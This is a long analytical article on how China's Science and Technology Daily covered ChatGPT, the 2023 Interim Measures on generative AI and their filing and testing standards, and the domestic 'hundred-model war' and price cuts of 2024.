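# Science and Technology Daily on ChatGPT and China's generative AI rules

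## The newspaper and its first reports on ChatGPT, February to May 2023

Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) is the official newspaper of China's Ministry of Science and Technology. It has been published in Chinese in Beijing since 1986, and it also has an English edition. It covers research news and science policy, and explains science to the general public. From February 2023 it printed articles about ChatGPT, the chatbot the American company OpenAI had released the previous November, and about the many Chinese systems that followed.

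The ministry promotes AI research and also helps regulate AI. In July 2023 it joined the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and other agencies in issuing the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which govern chatbots and similar tools. Chinese officials describe the aim of such rules as "development and safety", a set phrase that gives the two equal weight. The Chinese word for safety, 安全 (anquan), also covers security, including political security. The paper's coverage shows how people close to the ministry have weighed development against safety.

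### A ministry's newspaper

The most authoritative description of the paper's job comes from Xi Jinping, China's president and the general secretary of the Communist Party, who sent the staff a letter of congratulation on 1 January 2026, the paper's fortieth anniversary. The state news agency Xinhua paraphrased the letter in *Xi Congratulates Science and Technology Daily on Its 40th Anniversary* (2026). According to Xinhua, Xi praised the paper for keeping to "the central tasks of the Party and the country" and for promoting the Party's theories, interpreting science policy, reporting achievements and popularising knowledge. He asked it to tell China's innovation stories well, to reflect the voices of people who work in science and technology, and to help the country become strong and self-reliant in both.

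The minister of science and technology, Yin Hejun, read the letter aloud at a meeting in Beijing the same day. *Celebration Held to Mark S&T Daily Milestone* (2026), by Science and Technology Daily's staff reporters, reports that Yin wanted the paper's stories to increase confidence in innovation across society. Wu Jing, the paper's president, promised to carry out the spirit of the letter, uphold the truth and stay committed to facts. Nobody in either account asks the paper to look into the harm a new technology might do. The letter came almost three years after the first articles on ChatGPT, so it cannot explain them, but Yin spoke of a mission that the paper had already been fulfilling for 40 years. Still, the paper has not always been predictable. In 1989 it was one of the few Chinese newspapers to cover the protests in Tiananmen Square.

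Articles in an official newspaper differ in standing. A reporter's article carries the reporter's name, and most of its judgments come from the people interviewed, although the reporter and the editors choose whom to interview. A signed opinion piece gives its author's view. The English edition labels such pieces "Opinion". It also uses the label "Insight", under which *Chinese Large Models Lead Global Innovation* (Qi, 2026) mixed reported figures with the large claim in its headline. In the Chinese official press, a newspaper takes a position as an institution through unsigned editorials, which readers treat as a guide to the views of the body behind the newspaper. All the pieces on ChatGPT discussed below are reporters' articles or signed opinion, so none can be taken as a statement of the ministry's position.

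### How the paper explained ChatGPT

On 10 February 2023, the website of Global Times, another Chinese newspaper, republished a feature by Liu Yuanyuan, a reporter at Science and Technology Daily. *ChatGPT爆火,中国版本也要来了?* (roughly, "ChatGPT is a sensation: is a Chinese version coming too?"; Liu, 2023) opened with ChatGPT's 100 million monthly users in January, about two months after its launch. Liu credited this largely to a technique called pre-training.

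Many earlier AI systems learned from examples that people had labelled by hand, such as a photograph with the word "cat" attached. Su Zhong, who heads a technology centre at the research institute of the internet company Alibaba, told the paper that the cost of labelling had long kept algorithms from using larger collections of data. Pre-training avoids this cost by using existing text. Zhang Jiaxing, a scientist at the IDEA institute in southern China, compared the method to solving exercises in which the model must restore a missing word or half of a sentence. The original sentence provides the answer, so nobody has to label the text by hand.

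The model is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. For each gap in a text, it assigns a probability to every word that might fill it. The training program then calculates a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word actually in the text. The penalty is 0.69 (in natural logarithms) if that probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Models of the kind behind ChatGPT are trained on a version of this task in which they predict the next piece of text from everything before it, which is why they can write as well as fill gaps.

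Without labels to pay for, developers could use much more data, and with more data they could make good use of a bigger network. The result is what Chinese writers call a large model (大模型), a neural network with very many parameters, trained on very large data. Zhang put numbers on the growth for Liu. Around 2012 a deep-learning network had a few million parameters, around 2018 a mainstream pre-trained model had 100 million, and by early 2023 the most effective ones had several hundred billion. He spoke of an increase of several thousand times in a few years, which fits the stretch from 2018. Counted from 2012, his own figures give something closer to a hundred thousand times. Zhang added that the newer models have a structure that suits parallel training, so that many chips can share the work. (He meant the transformer, the T in ChatGPT.)

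Size mattered because, as Su described, the accuracy of pre-trained models in tests tended to rise with the amount of data and the number of parameters. Researchers elsewhere call such patterns scaling laws. These patterns gave companies a reason to spend heavily on models that did not yet earn any money.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, and it may continue a question with more questions. Zhang named two remedies, instruction learning and human feedback. In instruction learning, the model trains on requests paired with suitable responses. He thought this helped far more than ordinary fine-tuning, an older practice that gives a model some extra training for a single task. Human feedback, Zhang said, helps the model identify what people intend and makes the conversation smoother. In OpenAI's method, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a separate model learns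 to predict their rankings, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that would rank high.

None of these steps checks an answer against the facts. Pre-training favours probable words and feedback favours answers that people like, so a fluent but false answer can do well on both. Liu's explanation implies this, but neither Liu nor the experts in the article say so. Zhang Xiangyu, who leads basic research at the AI company Megvii, instead said that the key problems were to give a model logical reasoning and to have it learn the knowledge of the whole internet, and that ChatGPT had basically solved both.

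### The Chinese version

The second half of the feature is a roll call of Chinese developers.

- Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, told the paper that its project had the name Wenxin Yiyan (文心一言), in English Ernie Bot. It would finish internal testing in March and then open to the public.
- iFlytek, a speech-technology company, had already released more than 40 Chinese pre-trained models as open source. It had started on a generative large model in December 2022 and planned a product release for May, first in a study device for learners.
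- The IDEA institute had put out 98 open-source models under the name Fengshenbang (封神榜). It was combining earlier models and techniques into something like ChatGPT.
- 360, an internet security company, planned a prototype "as soon as possible".

Every item on this list comes from the organisation concerned. The iFlytek and 360 statements were answers on a platform where listed companies reply to investors, in a month when any link to ChatGPT helped a company's share price. Liu attributes each claim properly but asked no outsider whether the plans were realistic. Liu could have asked Wu Hequan, a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. At about that time, Wu advised companies to combine AI with real industries and not simply follow foreign firms into chatbots, according to Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*. The same newsletter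 notes that OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. The feature doesn't mention this, though it is a large part of why a Chinese version mattered.

Baidu kept only partly to its timetable. It showed Ernie Bot on 16 March, and its shares fell that day. *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut* (Taylor, 2023) put the loss in value at $3 billion. Selected users then tested the bot for more than five months, and the general public got access only in August, according to Reuters' *Baidu's ChatGPT-like Ernie Bot has more than 100 mln users* (2023). The newspaper, which had told its readers "next month", was not alone in passing on the earlier date, since Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, gave investors the same one later in February.

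### Risks, in other places

Liu mentions no risks. The statement from 360 uses the word 安全 ("safety" or "security"), but as a selling point, saying that generative AI could strengthen digital security.

The early date does not explain this, because ChatGPT's faults were already being reported in China. In the other feature on the Global Times website that day, *ChatGPT是颠覆性突破?*, Zhao also quoted people who found the system disruptive and the technology impressive, but gave the last part of the article to users' main complaint, that ChatGPT often talks nonsense with a straight face. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Zhao reported that it did worse on topics where the internet is full of errors and in languages other than English, including Chinese. It was also unreliable on events after 2021. When researchers at NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, gave it questions loaded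 with conspiracy theories, it produced convincing, unsourced text within seconds. NewsGuard's co-chief executive expected it to become the most powerful tool for spreading misinformation that the internet had seen.

The two reporters also got opposite answers about reasoning. Zhang Xiangyu told one of them that the problem was more or less solved, while Zhao listed advanced logic among the things ChatGPT could not do. Both articles relied on a few interviews, and neither reporter cited a test of reasoning, so the difference mainly reflects whom each reporter interviewed.

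Global Times also printed a signed opinion piece, *ChatGPT走红,但也带来治理风险*, in which Tang Jingtai explained hallucination, the production of natural, grammatical text that is false or empty, and argued that it would make false information online harder to govern. Pekingnology translated part of a forthcoming journal article that went much further. In it, Zhou Ting and Pu Cheng of the Communication University of China feared that ChatGPT would become a weapon of "cognitive warfare" because English-language sources dominate its training text. Part of their evidence was an exchange, widely shared in China, in which the chatbot supposedly said that the United States could shoot down a Chinese civilian balloon but denied China the same right. The newsletter's editor could not reproduce the answers. The example was weak, but it reflected a worry about political security that was already circulating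 in February 2023 and is absent from Liu's feature.

On 23 February, the English edition of Science and Technology Daily published *AI Chatbot* (Tang Zhexiao, 2023), a signed opinion piece warning that the new "oracle" had practical limitations and legal risks. Its list of problems was fairly complete for its time: confident but wrong answers, cheap disinformation on a large scale, bias, leaks of personal data, and plagiarism. The piece ended with a call for strong data protection and privacy policies. Tang quoted OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, a Stanford professor and the Washington Post, but no Chinese expert, company or official. The piece therefore presented these problems to English readers as faults of an American product, described by Americans. Tang did not discuss whether Ernie Bot would have the same faults.

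Within two weeks, the paper had run a feature in Chinese that mentioned no risks and an opinion piece in English that was mostly about risks. The two items show that someone at the paper knew the objections by late February and could get them into print. They are too small a part of what a national daily prints in two weeks to establish a policy of being positive at home and cautious abroad, and the difference between a news feature and an opinion column could explain much of the contrast.

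### The ministry's own answer

On 24 February, the day after that opinion piece appeared, a Reuters journalist asked at a government press conference how officials saw ChatGPT and how they would respond to the ethical issues it raised. Chen Jiachang, head of the ministry's department for high and new technology, replied first and at length. In the translation that Pekingnology published, he said large language models had "certain features of general AI" and saw vast possibilities for using ChatGPT in different sectors. He spent most of his answer describing Chinese progress, including 18 pilot zones for AI and diagnostic systems in more than 27,000 local medical institutions. He then listed four tasks for the ministry: an open system for innovation, wider use of AI in the economy and society, a governance system to keep AI secure and controllable, and international cooperation.

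Wang Zhigang, the minister at the time, answered the ethical part of the question. Wang called technology a double-edged sword and said that China took ethical measures for any new technology, including AI, so that it would bring benefit and do no harm. Dawn's *China sees potential in ChatGPT-like technology* (2023) also reports a blunter remark by Wang, that technologies like ChatGPT should not face too many limits, so that they can develop effectively. The remark is not in Pekingnology's translation, so the evidence for it is Dawn's report. It is consistent with the two officials' other comments, and was a notable thing for a minister to tell the press less than seven weeks before the CAC published its draft rules.

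Liu's feature follows the officials' order of interest fairly closely, covering the power of the technology first and then the strength of the Chinese contenders. But the officials, whom a journalist had asked about ethics, also spoke about control. Governance was one of Chen's four tasks and Wang's main subject. This evidence suggests that Liu was more one-sided than the ministry, and that instructions from above are unlikely to explain why the feature left out governance.

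### "Youth on Tech"

By May the paper's coverage was more reserved, at least in English. On 4 May 2023 it published *Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?* (Lin, 2023) to accompany the second episode of "Youth on Tech", its video series that brings together young scientists from several countries. Lin began with the draft rules of 11 April and then questioned whether ChatGPT counts as a technological revolution.

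Most of the guests doubted that ChatGPT was revolutionary. Muhammad Arif Mughal, an AI specialist at the University of Science and Technology Beijing, called it revolutionary only in the way it learns from a large amount of text. Li Zhinan, a doctoral student in computer graphics at Zhejiang University, said its advantages were scale and effectiveness, and its basic techniques were old. By then this was not a bold claim in China, since China Daily's *Is ChatGPT a high-tech breakthrough?* (2023) had carried an expert's view under the heading of progress, "not a revolution", on 9 February. The argument is also weaker than it seems, because if accuracy rises with size, as Su Zhong had told Liu in February, old methods at a new scale may do things that nobody could do before, and this matters more to users than whether the methods are new.

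Lin supplied what the February feature had left out about hallucination. Cam Tu Nguyen, a Vietnamese associate professor of AI at Nanjing University, argued that fluency is itself the danger, because people readily take a smooth answer as correct. Small errors then go unnoticed and accumulate until the misinformation does harm on a large scale. Lin added that OpenAI had admitted from the start that ChatGPT sometimes writes plausible nonsense, and that the nature of the training data and methods makes this hard to fix.

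The article covers jobs in less depth. Liu Xiuyun, a professor of biomedical engineering at Tianjin University, talked mainly about what AI could do in medicine, but also cited an Oxford survey's estimate that AI may replace about half of all traditional, repetitive jobs within 20 years. Lin does not identify the survey or explain the basis for the estimate, which would amount to well under half of all jobs. Nobody in the article discusses which workers in China might be affected.

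Nguyen expected school bans on ChatGPT to fail because students would find a way to use it anyway. She suggested a different kind of test, in which teachers compare students' answers with ChatGPT's.

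## The 2023 rules and how the paper presented them

On 11 April 2023, less than four weeks after Baidu first showed Ernie Bot, the CAC published the draft rules that Lin mentioned in May. It took public comments until 10 May. A heavily revised version, with "interim" added to its title, appeared on 13 July and took effect on 15 August.

The official text of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) names the heads of seven bodies: the CAC itself, the National Development and Reform Commission (which plans the economy), the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology and of public security, and the National Radio and Television Administration. They include Wang Zhigang, then head of the science ministry, to which the newspaper belongs. The CAC kept the lead, adopting the text at an internal meeting on 23 May, and the other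 six bodies agreed to it.

### From the draft to the final text

The table compares the draft, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with the final text.

| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public in mainland China only (Art. 2) |
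| Training data | Provider must ensure the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months (Art. 15) | Stop and remove it, retrain with no set deadline, and report it to the authorities (Art. 14) |
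| Users | Real identity required, profiling forbidden (Arts. 9, 11) | Neither rule |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warnings, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warnings, then suspension (Art. 21) |
| Banned content | Output must reflect "socialist core values"; no subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and so on (Art. 4) | Nearly the same list, plus harm to national security or the national image (Art. 4) |
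| Security assessment and filing | Every service to the public, before launch (Art. 6) | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise society (Art. 17) |

For developers, the change of scope probably mattered most. The final Article 2 exempts companies, universities and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. In *平衡与发展*, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), three lawyers at the Beijing firm Han Kun, wrote that this greatly lightened the burden on companies still developing a model. It also reassured companies that only wanted to use such tools in their own offices.

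The earlier duty on training data was close to impossible to meet, because nobody can ensure that all the text used in pre-training is true. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe the new wording as a move from an obligation about results to one about conduct. They think comments from companies, including Baidu, SenseTime and Megvii, helped bring about this and other changes.

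The fine was roughly $1,500 to $15,000, too little to trouble Baidu, so dropping it was mainly a signal. Under Article 21, offenders are still punished under other laws first, and some of those have much larger fines. The rules also became stricter in a few ways. Providers now had to report illegal content, and the content rules covered users as well as providers.

The drafters also added wording that encourages development. Article 3 commits the state to "placing equal emphasis on development and security" (发展和安全并重, translated by Sun and Zeng) and to inclusive and prudent supervision (包容审慎) that sorts services by type and grade. The draft had supported home-grown innovation but contained neither phrase. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a paper from Kobe University, 川島 (2025) calls the whole revision a sharp turn towards innovation.

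The shift did not extend to political content. In both versions, the first requirement for output concerns socialist core values, the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. The first prohibitions in both are against inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system.

### The paper on the draft

On 27 April, while the consultation was still open, the English edition published *Setting Guardrails for Generative AI* (Li, 2023), a report on the draft with sections on disinformation, intellectual property and privacy. The experts in the report supported regulation. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compared it to fitting brakes to a car before it goes on the road, and Teng Rui, a law professor, thought it was worth the cost to companies.

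Two of them also identified weaknesses in the draft. Xiao said the important part of the accuracy clause was the second half, which required measures against false information. The final text keeps only that half. Shi Xiaonan, a lawyer, asked regulators to consider whether they could enforce the rule, given how little anyone can see inside a model. Li's report is useful journalism because it included these criticisms, and it gave readers a fair idea of what would change.

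Science and Technology Daily was much less useful on the rules about content. Li reported under "disinformation" that generated content must not disrupt the economic and social order, but left out the rest of that clause in the draft, which begins with socialist core values and then forbids subversion and separatism. China Daily told its readers that under the draft AI content must not subvert state power or incite the overthrow of the socialist system, so not every official newspaper that publishes in English left this out.

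### "China's solution"

On 30 August, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, the English edition returned to the subject under its "Insight" label with *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (Gong, 2023). Gong begins by saying, without attributing the claim to anyone, that AI like ChatGPT has "uncontrollable risks" such as fraud and may endanger national security. The rest of the article is mostly about how little the rules will hinder generative AI.

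Most of the argument comes from Yin Ximing, an assistant professor of innovation management at the Beijing Institute of Technology. Yin says that some Western countries regulate through punishment or risk management and prefer strong supervision with graded risks, while China has chosen a more inclusive and prudent approach that is not one-size-fits-all. China also sorts services into grades, but it relies on registration, the English edition's word for filing (备案). Regulators therefore do not restrict innovation, Yin says, "as long as companies and research institutions uphold the principles of trust and safety". Yin sees this as a shift towards a "service-oriented government" that works with companies on problems.

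The contrast with the West doesn't hold up well. Grading risks is the opposite of treating every case alike, and Yin credits China with grading as well. The Han Kun lawyers suggested that China had borrowed the idea from the European Union's draft AI Act. China's grades also did not exist yet. Article 16 required the authorities to write them later, and Covington's *A Practitioner's Guide to China's New Generative AI Reg* (2023) pointed out that the rules do not define high-risk AI. Yin was also comparing a Chinese regulation in force with a European act that was still under negotiation in August 2023.

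In the article, Liang Zheng, deputy director of a science policy institute at Tsinghua University, makes the more modest claim that regulators are using more flexible methods because the effects of powerful generative AI are hard to predict. The revision supports this claim, since "effective measures", unlike a guarantee of accuracy, can change with the technology.

Gong also quotes two foreign sources as evidence of "global attention and praise". CNN had called the rules a "major step". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, had written in Foreign Policy that China had moved faster than the United States in regulating AI. As quoted, both remarks are about how early or how large the step was. Neither is an opinion on whether the rules are good, and neither supports Yin's claim about innovation.

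### What filing involves

Yin is largely right about research. A laboratory can train a model of any size, and a bank can use one internally, without filing anything under the Interim Measures. Zhang, a law professor, goes further in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and argues that the rules as a whole are lenient. Zhang thinks they give the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal to the industry that the state wants it to grow. Zhang sees this leniency as a danger as well as an advantage, because regulation that lags behind the technology could lead to accidents.

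The wording on filing is also mild. Article 17 requires providers to undergo a security assessment and to file under earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. As Bit Wise points out in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, those rules allow ten working days after a service starts, which suggests that filing is a simple notice. The Han Kun lawyers also noted that no law required a licence for generative AI as such.

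Launching a public chatbot is harder in practice. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, read the official documents and, between April and June 2024, interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through the process. They described two procedures with confusingly similar names. The first, the older algorithm filing, is mostly a formality. Services open to the public then usually go through a second filing, for large models. The company submits a self-assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, and opens accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. The lawyers disagreed on some details, such as whether provincial offices run the tests themselves, but all of Bit Wise's contacts expected content to be the main concern.

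The self-assessment has had a detailed standard since 29 February 2024, when Technical Committee 260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards, released document TC260-003. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks. Eight come under violating socialist core values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences and seven concern other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The company then runs these tests:

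- For training data, people check at least 4,000 items chosen at random, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Keyword searches and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check at least a tenth of the whole collection, with a pass mark of 98%.
- For answers, the company writes a bank of test questions covering all 31 risks. The recommended minimum is 2,000, with 50 or more for each risk in the first two groups. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk. People, keyword searches and a classifier each have to reach that figure.
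- For refusals, the company draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should not. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second.

A model has to answer nearly all of the second set of refusal questions, which must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that declined every political question would therefore fail. Other tests check whether the answers are acceptable.

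Chance has little effect on the result of the 90% test. For a sample of 1,000, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about one percentage point, so a model whose true rate is 87% will almost never pass. The difficulty of the questions matters far more, and the company could make the test easy because it writes the questions itself. This helps to explain why officials also try the models.

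Under the standard, companies should watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself, or helps with malware or biological weapons, but there is no separate test for any of these.

Another clause, which may matter as much as the tests for some developers, requires a company that builds its service on somebody else's foundation model to choose one that has already been filed. Covington had observed in August 2023 that Chinese cloud companies were offering foreign open-source models to local developers. Under this clause, developers could not use those models for public services unless somebody filed them in China.

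However, the drafters of TC260-003 included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, iFlytek and other companies that would have to comply with it, which gives some support to Yin's description of government and industry working together. The standard also lets a company report that it meets only some of the requirements, if it explains why and what it plans to do.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) keeps the 90% requirement for answers in its main text. The sampling methods and the other pass marks keep the same figures but have moved to an appendix "for reference". New clauses cover hidden backdoors in models and AI that runs on a user's own device.

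### Registration or licence

Scholars disagree about whether the assessment required before launch amounts to licensing. Zhang's introduction calls it a "licensing requirement", the first in the world for generative AI services. Yet in a passage that Bit Wise quotes, Zhang says lawyers have observed that many companies now merely register their assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Bit Wise also quotes, found that regulators treated registration more like licensing, by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

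The two procedures may explain much of the disagreement. Lawyers who deal mainly with the ordinary algorithm filing would see a formality, while those helping to launch a public chatbot would see officials with the power to hold it back. Bit Wise concludes that the authorities can keep a product offline if its content or safety does not satisfy them. A company cannot formally fail, but it can spend a long time repeating the cycle of testing and adjustment.

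In practice, that is a licence, at least for chatbots that anyone can use. The press treated it as one from the start. Sun and Zeng cite a report from early September 2023 that the first eleven companies had "received approval". One of them was Baidu, which opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, the day after Gong's article appeared. Yin could not have known about a standard that came out six months later, but the security assessment was already in Article 17, and Gong's article never mentions it. Yin's claim is sound for research and internal use, but for public services it depends entirely on the condition about "trust and safety", because officials decide when a company has met it.

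### What Gong leaves out

The largest omission is content control. Gong mentions fraud, national security and personal data, but not socialist core values or the ban on subversive content. Someone who knew the rules only from the English edition's April and August articles would not have known that Chinese chatbots have to give politically acceptable answers.

Gong also doesn't mention that Apple had removed more than a hundred ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store earlier that month, on official orders according to Zhang. Covington noted that many of the apps that disappeared from Chinese stores relied on foreign services. Nor does Gong say that the CAC had softened its draft, although this was the best available evidence for the article's argument. Saying so would have meant admitting that the April version, which the paper's experts had welcomed as a set of brakes, was too strict.

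Other state media shared the newspaper's general theme. China Daily's *Experts stress generative AI security* (2023), published on 10 August, reported officials and experts on the need to balance development and security. In *Chinese state media drums up support for country's AI development initiatives*, Jiang describes an opinion piece in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, predicting that generative AI would drive a new industrial revolution. Jiang writes that state media also remained cautious about the risks. Phrases like "inclusive and prudent" came from Article 3, so any official outlet could be expected to repeat them.

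In *财经三人谈:新规出台,如何推动生成式人工智能发展向上向善*, on the Chinese website of Global Times, 李, 姚 and 欧 praised the final rules for much the same reasons as Gong. Li Aijun, the first of the three, read them as supporting development and compared Article 14 to a safe harbour, in which a provider that deals promptly with illegal content avoids liability. But Li also said that the rules had reduced providers' transparency duties. Gong's article has no such detail about what companies must do. It is more distinctive for its contrast with Western regulation and its foreign quotations, which suit an English edition written largely for readers abroad.

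## The hundred-model war and the claim of Chinese leadership, 2023 to 2026

By the time Ernie Bot opened to the public, it had dozens of Chinese rivals. The Chinese press called this competition the hundred-model war (百模大战). Colville's *Hundred Model War*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Chinese political language, traces one of the earliest uses of the term to a March 2023 episode of the podcast OneMoreAI. There, an unnamed AI entrepreneur said that China plainly needed its own big model, and expected only a few strong ones to survive the competition.

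State media took up the phrase that year and used it more positively. According to Colville, Xinhua and People's Daily made it shorthand for a crowded, inventive domestic industry. It also appeared on CCTV, the state broadcaster, in a list of the top ten buzzwords of 2023. It reminds some readers of the Hundred Regiments Offensive of 1940, a campaign against the Japanese that the Communist Party later turned into legend.

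Reports differed on when the hundred-model war began. On 3 July 2023 the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News wrote that it was about to break out. That November, Fortune (2023) quoted an executive of the internet company Tencent saying it had begun. In June 2024 Science and Technology Daily reported that people in the industry believed it was now under way.

### Counting the models

Officials and journalists have published many totals, and they count different things.

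- In May 2023 a research institute under the science ministry counted at least 79 models with more than a billion parameters each, according to Cheng (2023), in *China making headway in large-scale AI models*. Beijing had 38 of them and Guangdong province 20.
- By October 2023 Chinese developers had released 238 large language models, a figure from Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu warns China's AI models rush risks wasting resources* (2023).
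- In March 2024 Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said that China had more than 100 models with at least a billion parameters.
- By August 2024 more than 180 generative AI services had completed filing and were open to the public, as Huang (2024), in *掘金超级应用*, reported for the China Securities Journal.
- By July 2025 China had released 1,509 large models out of 3,755 worldwide, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025), which cited figures from that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai.
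- In December 2025 the CAC announced that more than 700 generative AI products had completed filing, as reported in Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025).

These numbers don't form a single growth curve. Only the 79 of May 2023 and Liu's "more than 100" ten months later share a threshold, and they suggest much slower growth than the others. That threshold is low. By Zhang Jiaxing's figures, the most effective models of early 2023 were already several hundred times that size, though Colville describes Liu's hundred as the models substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT. China Daily gave no minimum size for the 1,509 and did not say whether two versions of one model count twice. The filing figures cover services, several of which can run on the same model, and leave out purely internal models.

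World rankings by number of models are just as sensitive to definitions. In June 2024, *"百模大战"之下* (Ni, Wang and Ren, 2024), a Global Times report, cited a count by the brokerage CLSA of at least 130 Chinese models. This was 40 percent of the world total, behind the United States with 50 percent. The 1,509 Chinese models counted in July 2025 were also 40 percent of the world total in that count. China therefore moved from second to first with the same share, while its number of models rose more than elevenfold. Different counting rules could easily explain much of this change.

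In August 2025 the English edition of Science and Technology Daily published the latest total as a graphic, *China Tops Global AI Model Count with over 1,500 Large Models Released* (Song, 2025). The headline is accurate, since it refers only to the number of models. Zhao Zhiyun, who heads the ministry's institute, had been franker about the limits of such a count when presenting the original 79 models in 2023. Zhao said that the United States and China together had 80 percent of the world's large models, but that China still had to narrow the gap with the United States. Zhao also saw too few models for vision and speech, and declining cooperation between universities and companies.

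### The price cuts of 2024

Wu and Cui (2024), two of the paper's reporters, reported in June in *大模型为何纷纷降价* (roughly, "Why are large models all getting cheaper?") that ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had all cut prices in May for businesses whose own software sends requests to a model. These customers pay by the token, a piece of text that in Chinese is usually one character or word. Input, the text they send, and output, the text that comes back, are priced separately because they use different amounts of computing.

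Wu and Cui reported the following prices, converted here to yuan per million tokens. They gave only the new price for DeepSeek, a start-up that had announced its cut on 6 May.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 (DeepSeek) | now 1 | now 2 |
| Qwen-Long (Alibaba) | from 20 to 0.5 | from 20 to 2 |
| Hunyuan-standard (Tencent) | from 10 to 4.5 | from 10 to 5 |

Alibaba cut the price of input tokens on Qwen-Long from 0.02 yuan to 0.0005 yuan per thousand, so a million input tokens cost 0.5 yuan instead of 20 yuan. Liu Weiguang, a senior vice president of Alibaba's cloud business, told customers that one yuan now bought two million tokens, the text of about five copies of the *Xinhua Dictionary*. Output prices fell less, so the saving depended on the mix of input and output. A company that sent a million tokens and received a million back would have paid 40 yuan before the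 cut and 2.5 yuan after it.

Wu and Cui offer two explanations for the price cuts. The first is technical improvement. Tan Dai, president of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, said this had made the cuts possible, and that the cuts were not just subsidies or losses taken to win revenue. Wu and Cui add that better algorithms get more work out of the same chips, and that some companies also run a model across many machines and schedule different jobs together. The second explanation is economies of scale, which the largest developers get from owning cloud businesses.

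Zhang Yi, chief executive of the research firm iiMedia, put more weight on commerce. Zhang thought no company could build a lasting technical lead and the big firms' models would grow more alike, so the firms competed on price. Consumers mostly paid nothing already, and the cuts were meant to win business customers, because a large number of users attracts investors, whose money decides who survives. Zhang compared this to the search engine business twenty years earlier.

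The timing supports Zhang's explanation. Engineering savings would reach different companies at different times, but these companies all cut prices within weeks of DeepSeek. Alibaba's new price also put Qwen-Long just below DeepSeek-V2, which cost 3 yuan for a million input tokens plus a million output tokens. According to a Reuters report published in Chinese by DW (2025), DeepSeek's price forced Alibaba to respond, and Baidu and Tencent then followed. Wu and Cui say only that DeepSeek was among the first. Cheaper computing may still explain how the companies could afford the cuts, but the article gives no figures for their costs, and without them nobody can tell how much of the fortyfold cut was efficiency and how much was subsidy.

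Wu and Cui give a fair account of the possible damage, reporting worries that service would get worse, companies would spend less on research and competition would turn vicious. Most start-ups had not followed the giants in cutting prices. Kai-Fu Lee, head of the start-up 01.AI, refused to match such prices, though he predicted a boom in everyday uses of large models in the second half of 2025. Fu Sheng, chief executive of Cheetah Mobile, thought that start-ups building large models would have to find a new way to make money. This picture of giants squeezing small firms leaves out that DeepSeek was itself a small firm. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July that the company did not care about the price war and was concentrating on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people.

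The reporters end with their own advice to developers, which is to work on their "inner strength" (内功) and make their models good as well as cheap, but they do not ask whether China needed so many models.

### Robin Li's objection

On 4 July 2024, less than three weeks after the article, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told the World AI Conference that the hundred-model war had wasted a great deal of resources, above all computing power. He granted that foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build, had helped China catch up, but said the industry was too excited by new releases. According to Chen's *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting*, he summed this up as "Shocking announcements today, epic updates tomorrow" and asked where the practical applications were.

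Li had said much the same in Shenzhen the previous November, so the speech was less sudden than Colville suggests in presenting it as a moment of truth for an official buzzword. Fortune China (2023), in *李彦宏:不断重复开发大模型是极大浪费*, quoted Li's view that China needed a million AI applications but not a hundred large models. Li compared large models to operating systems, because there are only a few and many developers depend on them. Baidu was selling its own large model, so it stood to gain if others gave up.

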